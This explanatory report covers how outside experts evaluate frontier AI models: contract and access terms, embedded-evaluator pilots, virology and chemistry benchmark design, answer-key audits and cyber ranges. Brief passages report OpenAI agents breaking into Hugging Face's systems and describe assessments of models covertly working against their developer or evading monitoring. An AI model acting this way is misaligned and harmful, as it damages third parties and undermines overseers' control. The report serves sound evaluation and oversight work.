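Robustness means testing the same safety claim by a different method. If SecureBio and a developer reach the same conclusion with different questions, each result makes the other more credible. Assessors need more time with the model to do this, and perhaps a version with little safety training, although those who try to defeat the safeguards need a version that has them. An outside organisation with its own tests is the natural choice for this work. The Forum would also accept the developer's own staff if they were sufficiently independent of the original testers. Such staff may well think of a different method, though they would still work for the developer whose claim they are testing.

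Supplementation means adding knowledge or capacity that the developer lacks, for instance by having a biosecurity specialist design a test. Contractors and network members are well suited to this because the developer needs their skill more than their independence. For classified subjects, the developer may need a government team.

The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a capability threshold, while one near or above it might also need robustness testing. These suggestions describe what its member companies do or have considered, and none is an obligation. A developer would confuse the purposes if it hired three virologists to write a test and later cited their involvement as independent confirmation, because writing the test only supplements the developer's staff.

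### What a protocol has to settle

The developer and the experts have to agree on practical terms before work starts. The EU Code of Practice sets some of these terms for developers that sign it, and OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts.

**Model version and information.** Under the Code, evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal calculations and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Teams should also receive relevant information such as the model's specifications, training data and earlier test results.

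OpenAI has a narrower default, which is to provide models it intends to release and give deeper access when an evaluation requires it. For GPT-5, cybersecurity and biosafety testers used versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the chain of thought. The practical difference is that OpenAI decides whether deeper access is necessary. A biologist with only the public version may be unable to prove that she needs a helpful-only version until she has used one.

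**Time and computing power.** The Code treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods, including the time needed to design, debug and run the tests and analyse the results. Teams also need enough computing power for long runs and repeats. OpenAI's published extracts contain no minimum period.

Short visits can leave experts with incomplete records. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they needed six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

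A developer can reasonably require experts who handle an unprotected model to use secure systems, but the experts' data also needs protection from the developer. The Code forbids signatories to undermine an outside evaluation by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, a developer could read a private set of questions and, deliberately or not, train its next model on the answers. OpenAI says it has offered testers "zero-data retention where needed". However, a developer that keeps no records cannot check whether a tester misused the model.

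**Confidentiality and publication.** Outside assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI. According to one contract extract, they may use their work for research and academic publication only if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information includes the output of unreleased models, the assessors' own work product and the terms of the contract.

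Another extract has looser confidentiality terms. They exempt results from a publicly released version of the model, and most expire after two years, except those covering trade secrets. Under both extracts, an assessor's ability to publish depends partly on whether OpenAI releases the model. A finding serious enough to make the company cancel a release could therefore be among the hardest to publish.

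**Pay and conflicts of interest.** OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money, free use of its models or both, and some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result. The Code sets a broader test of independence, under which an external evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. A single fee need not create dependence, but a small firm that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet this test. The Code does not specify what share of income counts as dependence.

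### Whether paid experts are independent

OpenAI defends its terms partly on practical grounds. Assessors need stable funding, and specialists can rarely afford to work unpaid. If developers paid nobody, testing would fall to the few organisations with rich donors. Confidentiality agreements also let a company show outsiders information it would otherwise keep secret, and a review before publication can catch factual mistakes. OpenAI points out that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, which have all tested its models, published reports after such a review.

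Critics doubt that unconditional payment is enough, because an assessor who writes a harsh report will get paid but may not get invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess.

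The Hugging Face investigation provides some evidence for this concern. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. Both stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their decisions about drafting and redaction.

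An assessor who refuses a fee is still not fully independent, because the developer controls access. The same would be true if a public fund paid the assessor. Assessors would have more freedom if the developer could not exclude them from the next evaluation, but that would probably require a law or a multi-year contract.

A contractor's list of errors in a laboratory protocol is useful no matter who pays for it, because another biologist can check each error. Independence matters more for judgments that others cannot easily check, such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

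### What came of the embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon did the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why they are needed. Outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But a model can cause harm while the company is still using it internally, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by querying the model.

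Altman said that evaluators would have "employee-like access", and Amodei said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both of their companies wanted strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would also make evaluators, who are scarce, more dependent on a single developer.

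The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only confidential information redacted, not approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. This was a concession from OpenAI, whose 2025 contract extract required written approval.

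Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. An open letter from evaluators had argued against such commercial ties. Accenture might also fail the EU Code's independence test, depending on how much the partnership is worth to it. In October, the companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

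OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assignments below come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and announcements by two of the assessors: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

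| Assessor | Assignment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
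| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can examine at least one internal model but cannot publish results about it. The six weeks also include Christmas and New Year. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see the full findings.

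Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and criticised the lack of access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

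Approved employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, a protocol that gives evaluators access to staff also needs to specify what staff can safely say.

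Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes, rightly it seems, that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. The pilot is a clear improvement in one respect, because Apollo and Transluce can publicly explain the conditions of their work and how redactions affected their conclusions. In the 2025 contract extract, even the agreement's terms were confidential.

Little has changed so far for chemists and biologists. All four assignments concern how models behave and how OpenAI supervises them, and none covers whether a model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI had promised more in September, when its priorities included audits of its chemical, biological and cyber capability tests, according to *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), a Russian report on its principles for outside assessments.

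### Limits in weapons-related fields

An expert in these fields may have good reasons not to publish everything, even if the developer has no objection. Spreading true information, such as which step of a process a model explains unusually well, can create a risk known as an information hazard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore sorts the results of biological evaluations by who should see them.

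| Audience | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general methods, participants' expertise, main findings and limitations; usually also the models tested and example tasks |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and techniques used to strengthen the model |
| Only those who need it to manage the risk | Specific vulnerabilities, specialised training data and private question sets |

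How widely evaluation results are shared can depend on the findings. A developer might share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less likely to be harmful.

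Withholding dangerous details is sensible, but the public may then see less evidence when results are bad than when they are good. Withholding the full threat model also prevents outside biologists from checking whether the evaluators tested the right step. A company could also describe an embarrassing result as hazardous to avoid publishing it. A protocol can reduce that risk by having someone other than the developer, such as a government specialist, decide what is too dangerous to publish.

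When a specialist's knowledge is classified, even a grade can reveal a secret. If the specialist marks one design as correct and another as wrong, the developer may learn something that the specialist has no right to disclose. The parties need to agree beforehand whether the developer will receive individual grades, an overall judgment or only a warning. They may also need to work in a secure facility, since the specialist may not be able to discuss the reasons for a grade elsewhere.

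Under the US Export Administration Regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Published information is generally exempt, but an expert's unpublished correction to a production method might not be. A team with members from several countries may therefore need legal advice, and perhaps a licence, before it shares its results internally.

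Security researchers face legal risk because probing a computer system without permission can be a crime. In a 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI promised to treat good-faith research as authorised under US hacking law and not to sue over accidental violations. It also waived claims under copyright law for getting round technical controls, and waived conflicting restrictions in its terms of use. In return, researchers had to stay within the listed systems and keep their findings confidential until OpenAI authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

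A company's promise not to take legal action binds only that company. If a test reaches another organisation's server, that organisation can still take legal action. The policy also covers only security flaws, so it doesn't protect a biologist who asks a model for a dangerous protocol to see whether it will comply. She needs separate written permission, because her questions will look much like those of someone planning an attack.

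## How do biologists and chemists build and calibrate tests?

Biologists and chemists usually start building a test by listing the steps an attacker in the threat model would have to take and marking those at which people usually fail. A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can get someone past the marked steps. Its result depends on whether the experts chose the right steps, wrote sound questions and compared the model with the right people.

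### Choosing the bottlenecks

According to the Frontier Model Forum, experts look for bottlenecks by studying past attempts to cause harm and what stops people today. A bottleneck may be a difficult technique, missing knowledge or a practical problem such as avoiding detection. Bottlenecks also depend on the attacker's route, so testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon requires different questions from testing whether it can help someone steal one.

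The choice of which steps to test can change how models rank. Suppose a plan has three steps, and a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each of the first two but only a 5% chance of completing the last. The chance of completing all three is 1.25%. A model that made the first two steps certain would raise this to 5%, while a model that only raised the chance of completing the last step to 50% would raise it to 12.5%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but in this example, evaluators who tested only the first two steps would wrongly rank the first model as more helpful.

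A bottleneck assessment is better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. If an attacker needs every step and the model leaves one as hard as before, the risk has barely changed, however well the model does on the rest. But if the model removes every known bottleneck, an attacker who lacks materials or a laboratory may still fail. The Forum says that developers of such a model may add safeguards as a precaution or simulate a larger part of the attack.

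The reassurance holds only if an attacker cannot get around the step, for example by paying someone else to do it or using a second model. Evaluators usually test one model at a time, but the Forum warns that an attacker could combine a model that is good at ideas with another that is good at practical details. A result can also go out of date within months as people find better ways to prompt a model or give it new tools, so the Forum suggests leaving a safety margin or treating the result as valid for a limited time.

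### Writing questions for a bottleneck

Suppose virologists decide that beginners usually get stuck because they can't tell why an experiment has failed. A test question could then describe a failed experiment, perhaps with a photograph, and ask for the likely cause.

The questions in these tests should require tacit knowledge that a web search would not turn up. But the less a question relies on published knowledge, the harder it is for anyone else to check the answer, and this conflict causes much of the difficulty of building the tests. For example, a virologist may know from ten years at the bench that a certain appearance means contamination, but have no paper to cite for it.

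### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety (a US non-profit) and other researchers built the Virology Capabilities Test around laboratory troubleshooting. PhD-level virologists wrote and validated its 322 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* (2025). The questions require basic knowledge of virology, tacit knowledge, and the ability to interpret images from laboratory work.

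Each question comes with a list of statements, and test-takers get credit only if they select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. With five statements there are 32 possible selections, so guessing rarely works. But a virologist who judges four of the five correctly gets no credit for the question, so a low score on this test does not mean that someone knows little.

The virologists who provided the human baseline could use the internet and answered questions chosen for their own specialisms. Virology is so broad that someone who has spent a career on influenza may never have grown a herpesvirus, and would do badly on questions about it despite being an expert on influenza. If every virologist had answered every question, the expert baseline would have been lower and the models would have looked better by comparison.

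The virologists averaged only 22.1%, even on questions matched to their specialisms. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the test. The researchers also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered, and o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. All but one of the leading models they tested scored above the expert average.

An expert average of 22.1% could mean that the questions are hard or that some of the official answers are wrong, and the human scores alone can't settle this. The models' scores help a little, because a model that had never seen the official answers could hardly match them so often if most were arbitrary. This argument fails if the questions have leaked into training data. Other virologists still have to examine the questions one at a time to find which answers are wrong.

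### Where models stand in 2026

Models now score well above the expert baseline. SecureBio's result of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra is nearly three times the expert average. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, a US company that releases open-weight models, also includes results on a newer benchmark, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The 13 models it compares scored between 48.3% and 61%, while experts scored 31% on questions matched to their specialisms.

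The expert baseline for the Virology Capabilities Test varies slightly between publications. The original figure was 22.1%, SecureBio used 21.6% in 2026, and Reflection AI reports 21.1% for questions without images. Reflection AI also lists 279 questions in the test instead of 322. The differences in the baseline are tiny compared with the models' lead, but they would matter if a model scored close to it, so evaluators should say which version of a test they used.

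Once a model outperforms experts, developers can no longer use the expert baseline to rule out risk, which is one of its main uses. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers can treat expert performance as a threshold. If a novice with a model does much worse than an expert on the key tasks, the bottleneck probably remains. This reasoning assumes that people well below expert level pose little risk. The test can still show which models are stronger after they exceed the threshold.

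The Forum's rule also concerns a novice using a model, whereas the Virology Capabilities Test scores the model alone. Evaluators could find out how much of the model's ability a novice could use by giving the same questions to novices with and without the model.

### Tests in chemistry

Chemistry has several broad tests of knowledge and reasoning. The most useful for comparing models with people is ChemBench, which Mirza, Alampara and colleagues published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025. The team wrote some of its more than 2,700 questions by hand, drawing on sources such as university exams, and generated others semi-automatically from chemical data. At least two scientists besides the author reviewed each question.

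Nineteen chemists then answered a subset of the questions and could use web search on some of them. The best models did better on average than the best of the chemists, but they struggled with some basic tasks and were often confident when they were wrong.

That overconfidence could matter more for safety than the average score. A trained chemist may notice that a confident answer makes no sense, but a beginner probably won't, and may waste materials or get hurt. The human comparison is less demanding than the one in virology. Only nineteen chemists took part, and the subset covered many branches of chemistry, so each of them faced questions from outside their own field. The result is good evidence that models know more chemistry than any one chemist, but weaker evidence that they know more about synthesis than someone who does it every day.

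*ChemEval* (2024) takes its tasks from the work of chemical researchers. It calls the chemistry in an earlier science benchmark too simple, and questions whether another set of tasks, which reused public datasets, covered enough of what research requires. It reports significant differences between general models and models specialised for chemistry, so an evaluator who tested only a general model could miss what an attacker might get from a specialised one.

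None of this directly tests whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, because the questions may not cover the few steps that are hard enough to stop an attacker.

There is much less public evidence on chemical weapons than on biological ones. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 list of commonly used benchmarks included one for practical biology research but none for practical chemistry. The closest was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has questions on chemical security, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Its questions test knowledge that might interest an attacker but don't test the whole task.

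Some developers look at chemistry separately. Reflection AI's report has a section on chemical weapons, and the Amazon study included chemical attack plans. But no public chemical-weapons test appears to have both hundreds of expert-written questions and a baseline from chemists whose specialisms match the questions. Virology has had a test like this since 2025.

Secrecy probably explains part of this gap, since a detailed question about making a chemical weapon could help someone make one. Using biology as an indicator for chemistry, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent, is risky because the bottlenecks may differ. An attacker might struggle to keep cells alive when making a biological weapon, but to obtain restricted ingredients when making a chemical one. A model's score on virology questions is weak evidence of whether it could help someone obtain those ingredients, and a question set in either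 field would not test this unless the experts had included acquisition in the threat model.

### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Developers keep the questions in weapons-related tests private, so outsiders can rarely check them. Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions in more than 100 subjects, is a useful substitute. Its rules exclude content about weapons of mass destruction, but specialists wrote and reviewed its questions much as they would for a private test, so its mistakes show how such a process can fail.

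In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientific research, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse used its literature-search tool, Crow, and independent specialists to compare each official answer and its explanation with published research. About 30% of the answers conflicted directly with peer-reviewed papers, about 50% had support, and about 20% depended on how the question was interpreted. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

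One of the questions was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, that some chemists doubt it behaves like a noble gas, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out, so a chemist who gave a sensible answer would have been marked wrong.

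The audit has its own weaknesses. FutureHouse promotes the idea that AI can search the literature well, and it used its own tool for the search. Checking answers against published papers also works badly for questions based on unpublished laboratory experience, the kind that a test of tacit knowledge most needs. An answer that conflicts with a paper may also be right, because the paper may be mistaken.

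The benchmark's makers responded with their own figures in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which describes two audits of 300 questions each. Specialists checked the answers, and the question writers could reply. After the first audit, the team removed or revised questions with similar faults. After the second, the estimated disagreement rate was 15.4% across all subjects. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions estimated the rate at about 18%.

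Most of the gap between the two sides may come from how they counted. Phan and colleagues found that their 18% rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. In examples they gave, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed, and they argued that judging a question fairly takes several reviewers and a reply from the question's author. They also explained that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option listed, which an auditor might mistake for a claim that the option is perfect.

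These are reasonable points, and 18% is probably a better estimate for the revised benchmark than 30%, though it is still nearly one question in five. Question writers also had an incentive to defend their own questions, since an accepted question brought co-authorship and possibly a prize of up to $5,000.

### How the errors got through

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, so a lack of qualifications is unlikely to be the main reason. The instructions were a bigger problem, because reviewers did not have to verify the full explanation for an answer if that would take more than five minutes, and they concentrated on whether the question followed the guidelines. A specialist can tell in five minutes whether a question is clear and looks difficult, but checking the answer could take an afternoon in the literature, especially when the question is meant to be impossible to look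 up.

The way the team selected questions made this worse. Several leading models tried each question before it could reach a human reviewer. If the answer was an exact word or number, all of them had to get it wrong. If the question was multiple-choice, one model could get it right, to allow for a lucky guess. This removed easy questions but favoured those with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

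The submission counts indicate how strong the effect could be. The team logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 passed the screening by models. If only 5% of the attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer and all of these passed, they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The real figure is unknown, partly because authors could revise a question and try again. But even careful authors could have produced a set with many errors, and reviewers were allowed to skip checking the answers.

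The prizes also encouraged trick questions and ambiguous wording, because authors needed questions that models failed, and these can take less effort to write than hard scientific problems. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities face the same temptation when they want questions that the latest model can't yet answer.

### What wrong answers do to a score

Errors in a test's answer key mostly make a model look weaker than it is. If 18% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 82%. OpenAI's indicative threshold for GPT-Rosalind-6 was 80% on a different test. If a developer set a similar threshold on a test with this many errors, even a perfect model would barely reach it, and the developer could wrongly find a score of 75% reassuring. Human experts lose points in the same way, so comparing a model with a human baseline is safer than relying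 on a fixed percentage.

In a later and larger review, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions using outside specialists, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The reviewers accepted questions cautiously, and many faults lay in the explanation or the formatting, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

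One chemistry question about a protein complex bound to lipids used incorrect molecular masses, so no answer could be correct. A chemist who worked through the calculation would have found the mistake, but a reviewer who only read the question could easily have missed it.

On text-only questions where the reviewers had changed the problem or the answer, models' accuracy rose by about 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. Across all text-only questions, accuracy rose by about 7 to 12 points. Some of this gain could be circular, because Zhai and colleagues used models to help find and check corrections, which may have brought the corrected answers closer to those models tend to give. They also work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. Their experts made the final decisions, but a review that kept models out of the correction process would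 be more convincing.

### Checking answers independently

The simplest protection is a second specialist who answers the question without seeing the official answer. Someone who sees it first will tend to look for reasons why it is right. But evaluators can't just delete every question on which the two specialists differ. Virologists averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so if the second specialist did no better than that, the rule would remove more than three-quarters of the questions, including many good ones. The check needs more than one stage:

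1. The author writes the question, the answer and the reasons for it, citing papers or laboratory records.
2. A specialist in the same narrow field answers it without seeing any of this.
3. If their answers differ, the second specialist reads the author's reasons and records whether they are convincing.
4. If the two still disagree, a third specialist with no stake in the question decides whether to keep it, correct it or mark it as disputed.

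If the second specialist spent an hour checking each question, a test of 322 questions would take about eight weeks of full-time work, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements. That is a lot to ask of a small pool of virologists, so a developer might do better with 100 reliable questions than with 300 unreliable ones. It should also pay authors for questions that pass the check, whether or not a model answers them correctly.

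### Handling disputed questions

Evaluators need to decide how to treat disputed questions before they see how a model performs. The change from 18% to 25% in the review of Humanity's Last Exam came entirely from the rule for counting dissent. A developer that chose its rule after seeing the results could remove the questions that made its model look dangerous and give a scientific reason for each removal.

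Removing every disputed question also has a drawback. Specialists are most likely to disagree about things they learned in the lab, so the test would shift back towards textbook knowledge. Zhai and colleagues kept their 689 uncertain questions as a separate set and labelled each with the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who could resolve it. An evaluator could do the same and report the model's score with and without the disputed questions. If the model crosses a threshold on only one of the two scores, whoever decides whether to release it should know.

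### Setting the baseline

Each question's baseline should come from people who work in the specialism it tests and who did not write or review the questions. If the evaluator can't find anyone suitable for a question, it is better to report no baseline for it than to use one from people in a neighbouring specialism.

A drawback of matching is that each person answers fewer questions. If someone answers only ten, one lucky or unlucky answer moves their score by ten percentage points, so evaluators who claim that a model beat a certain share of experts should state how many questions each expert answered. They should also publish the experts' time limits, pay and access to reference material.

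If a threat model is about novices, the test also needs a novice baseline, because an expert baseline alone can't show how much the model helps them. For example, if novices score 5% with a search engine and 20% with the model, and experts score 22%, the model has brought novices close to expert level on that bottleneck.

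## What do security specialists do in cyber evaluations?

In cyber evaluations, security specialists do most of their work before and after the test, because a program can often check whether a model broke into a system. Specialists who build biology tests, by contrast, spend much of their time making sure that the official answers are right. Security specialists make the tasks resemble real attacks, estimate how hard each task would be for a person, and judge what a success means for systems outside the test. They also have to keep the model away from real organisations, which evaluators failed to do several times in 2026.

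### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it uses capture-the-flag tasks extensively because they suit many skills and levels of difficulty. In these tasks, the model has to find a hidden string of text. AISI also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity. A model that fails to break into websites may still be good at finding flaws in other software, so someone who knows the field has to choose a balanced set of tasks.

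Specialists also decide how difficult each task is. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an apprentice-level task suits someone with less than a year's experience, while an expert-level task typically requires ten years or more. These labels are easy to understand but only a rough guide, because someone who has defended company networks for a decade may never have taken apart an unfamiliar program to see how it works.

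No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But these tasks test skills separately, while a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that testing tasks separately underestimates the risk, but missing these failures would more naturally make a model look more capable than it is.

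A cyber range tests the skills together on a simulated network. Specialists choose the machines, the weaknesses in them and the routes an attacker could take. Irregular plans its scenarios with attack trees, diagrams that show what an attacker must achieve before each step becomes possible. Without this planning, a model might reach the goal through a shortcut that no real company would leave open.

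Cyber ranges vary widely in difficulty. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes ten, from guessing a website's password to simulating real attacks. It also uses ranges to test defensive work, such as responding to an incident. A claim that a model "completed a cyber range" therefore means little unless the evaluator describes the network and its defences.

### The Last Ones

AISI built a range called The Last Ones, in which a model has to steal sensitive data from a protected database on a simulated company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The model must explore the network, steal login details, move between machines and analyse unfamiliar software. Evaluators can record how far it gets even if it never reaches the database.

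In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. These averages are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure the share of the work completed, because one difficult step may take longer than ten easy ones.

By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the range in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be chance. However, the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

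The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding from this that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the range.

The successes on The Last Ones also need interpretation, because the range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, and said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. Anyone who has monitored a company's network would know that a 32-step attack gives defenders many chances to notice it.

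RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to cyber evaluations, and AISI plans to build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Specialists will then have to decide how good the defenders should be. A model that a bank's security team would stop within minutes might go unnoticed for weeks at a small hospital, so one range could not represent both.

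The computing limit also affects the results. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and expected performance to keep improving with a higher cap. A model may therefore fail an attempt only because it ran out of tokens.

### Estimated and measured times

AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, or about 38 minutes a step. Its post on Mythos Preview doesn't explain how it made this estimate. If specialists estimate each step and add up the times, they can easily leave out the hours that people lose on wrong turns. When evaluators instead time qualified people doing the task, the result includes those hours.

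The difference matters because evaluators use human times to make claims about how quickly AI is improving. AISI assigns a human time to each task in a separate set of shorter exercises, runs models on all of them, and estimates a "time horizon", the length of task at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes, which is the time an expert would take and not a limit on how long the model can work.

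Specialists measured the human times for just over a third of these tasks and estimated the rest. If they had overestimated every task by the same proportion, the models' time horizons would be too long but would still double at the same rate. Errors that affect only the longest tasks are more serious because they change that rate. Suppose the best model's time horizon appears to rise from one hour to four hours over eight months, doubling every four months. If an expert needs only two hours for the "four-hour" tasks, the time horizon has doubled just once in those eight months, half as fast as it appeared.

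AISI has the least evidence for tasks that take eight hours or more. It has only six of them, with few measured times. These tasks are also too easy for the newest models. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit on computing, so they can no longer be used to measure the upper limit of its ability.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI checked whether any single model was responsible for the February figure, and found that leaving any one out gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check can't detect errors in the human times, because every model faces the same tasks. METR's separate tests of software engineering are more reassuring, because AISI calculated a similar doubling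 time of 4.2 months from them.

AISI has only two ranges, so it doesn't use The Last Ones to calculate time horizons. Mythos Preview completed one task with an estimated length of 20 hours, and not reliably, so it would be wrong to say that the model has a 20-hour time horizon.

Measured completion times can be unreliable, because a specialist who has seen a similar system before may finish in half the time, and someone with no reason to hurry may take longer. An evaluator who publishes a time horizon should state how many of the longest tasks people actually completed, because the longest tasks have the most influence on claims about the newest models.

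### Checking vulnerabilities that models report

Mythos Preview did so well on Anthropic's existing benchmarks that the company began testing whether it could find unknown flaws in real software. A model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has found. But these tests have no hidden string that the model can retrieve to prove it succeeded, so evaluators need people to check the results.

Software can do part of the specialists' work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a standard tool can confirm that a program has mishandled its memory, a common source of security flaws. When Anthropic used this tool with an earlier model, all 112 bugs the company reported in the Firefox browser were real. The tool cannot show how serious a bug is, which depends on whether an attacker can reach the faulty code and what they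 would gain.

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that security contractors had reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports by hand. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that the public still didn't know how often the model had flagged code with nothing wrong with it.

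Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) answered part of this objection in May. Six outside security firms, with Anthropic checking a few cases itself, examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated as high or critical in severity. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were real and deserved a high or critical rating, so the reviewers lowered the rating of almost a third of the real flaws. This result is less favorable than the 89% agreement in April, but it is probably a better guide because the sample was almost nine times as large.

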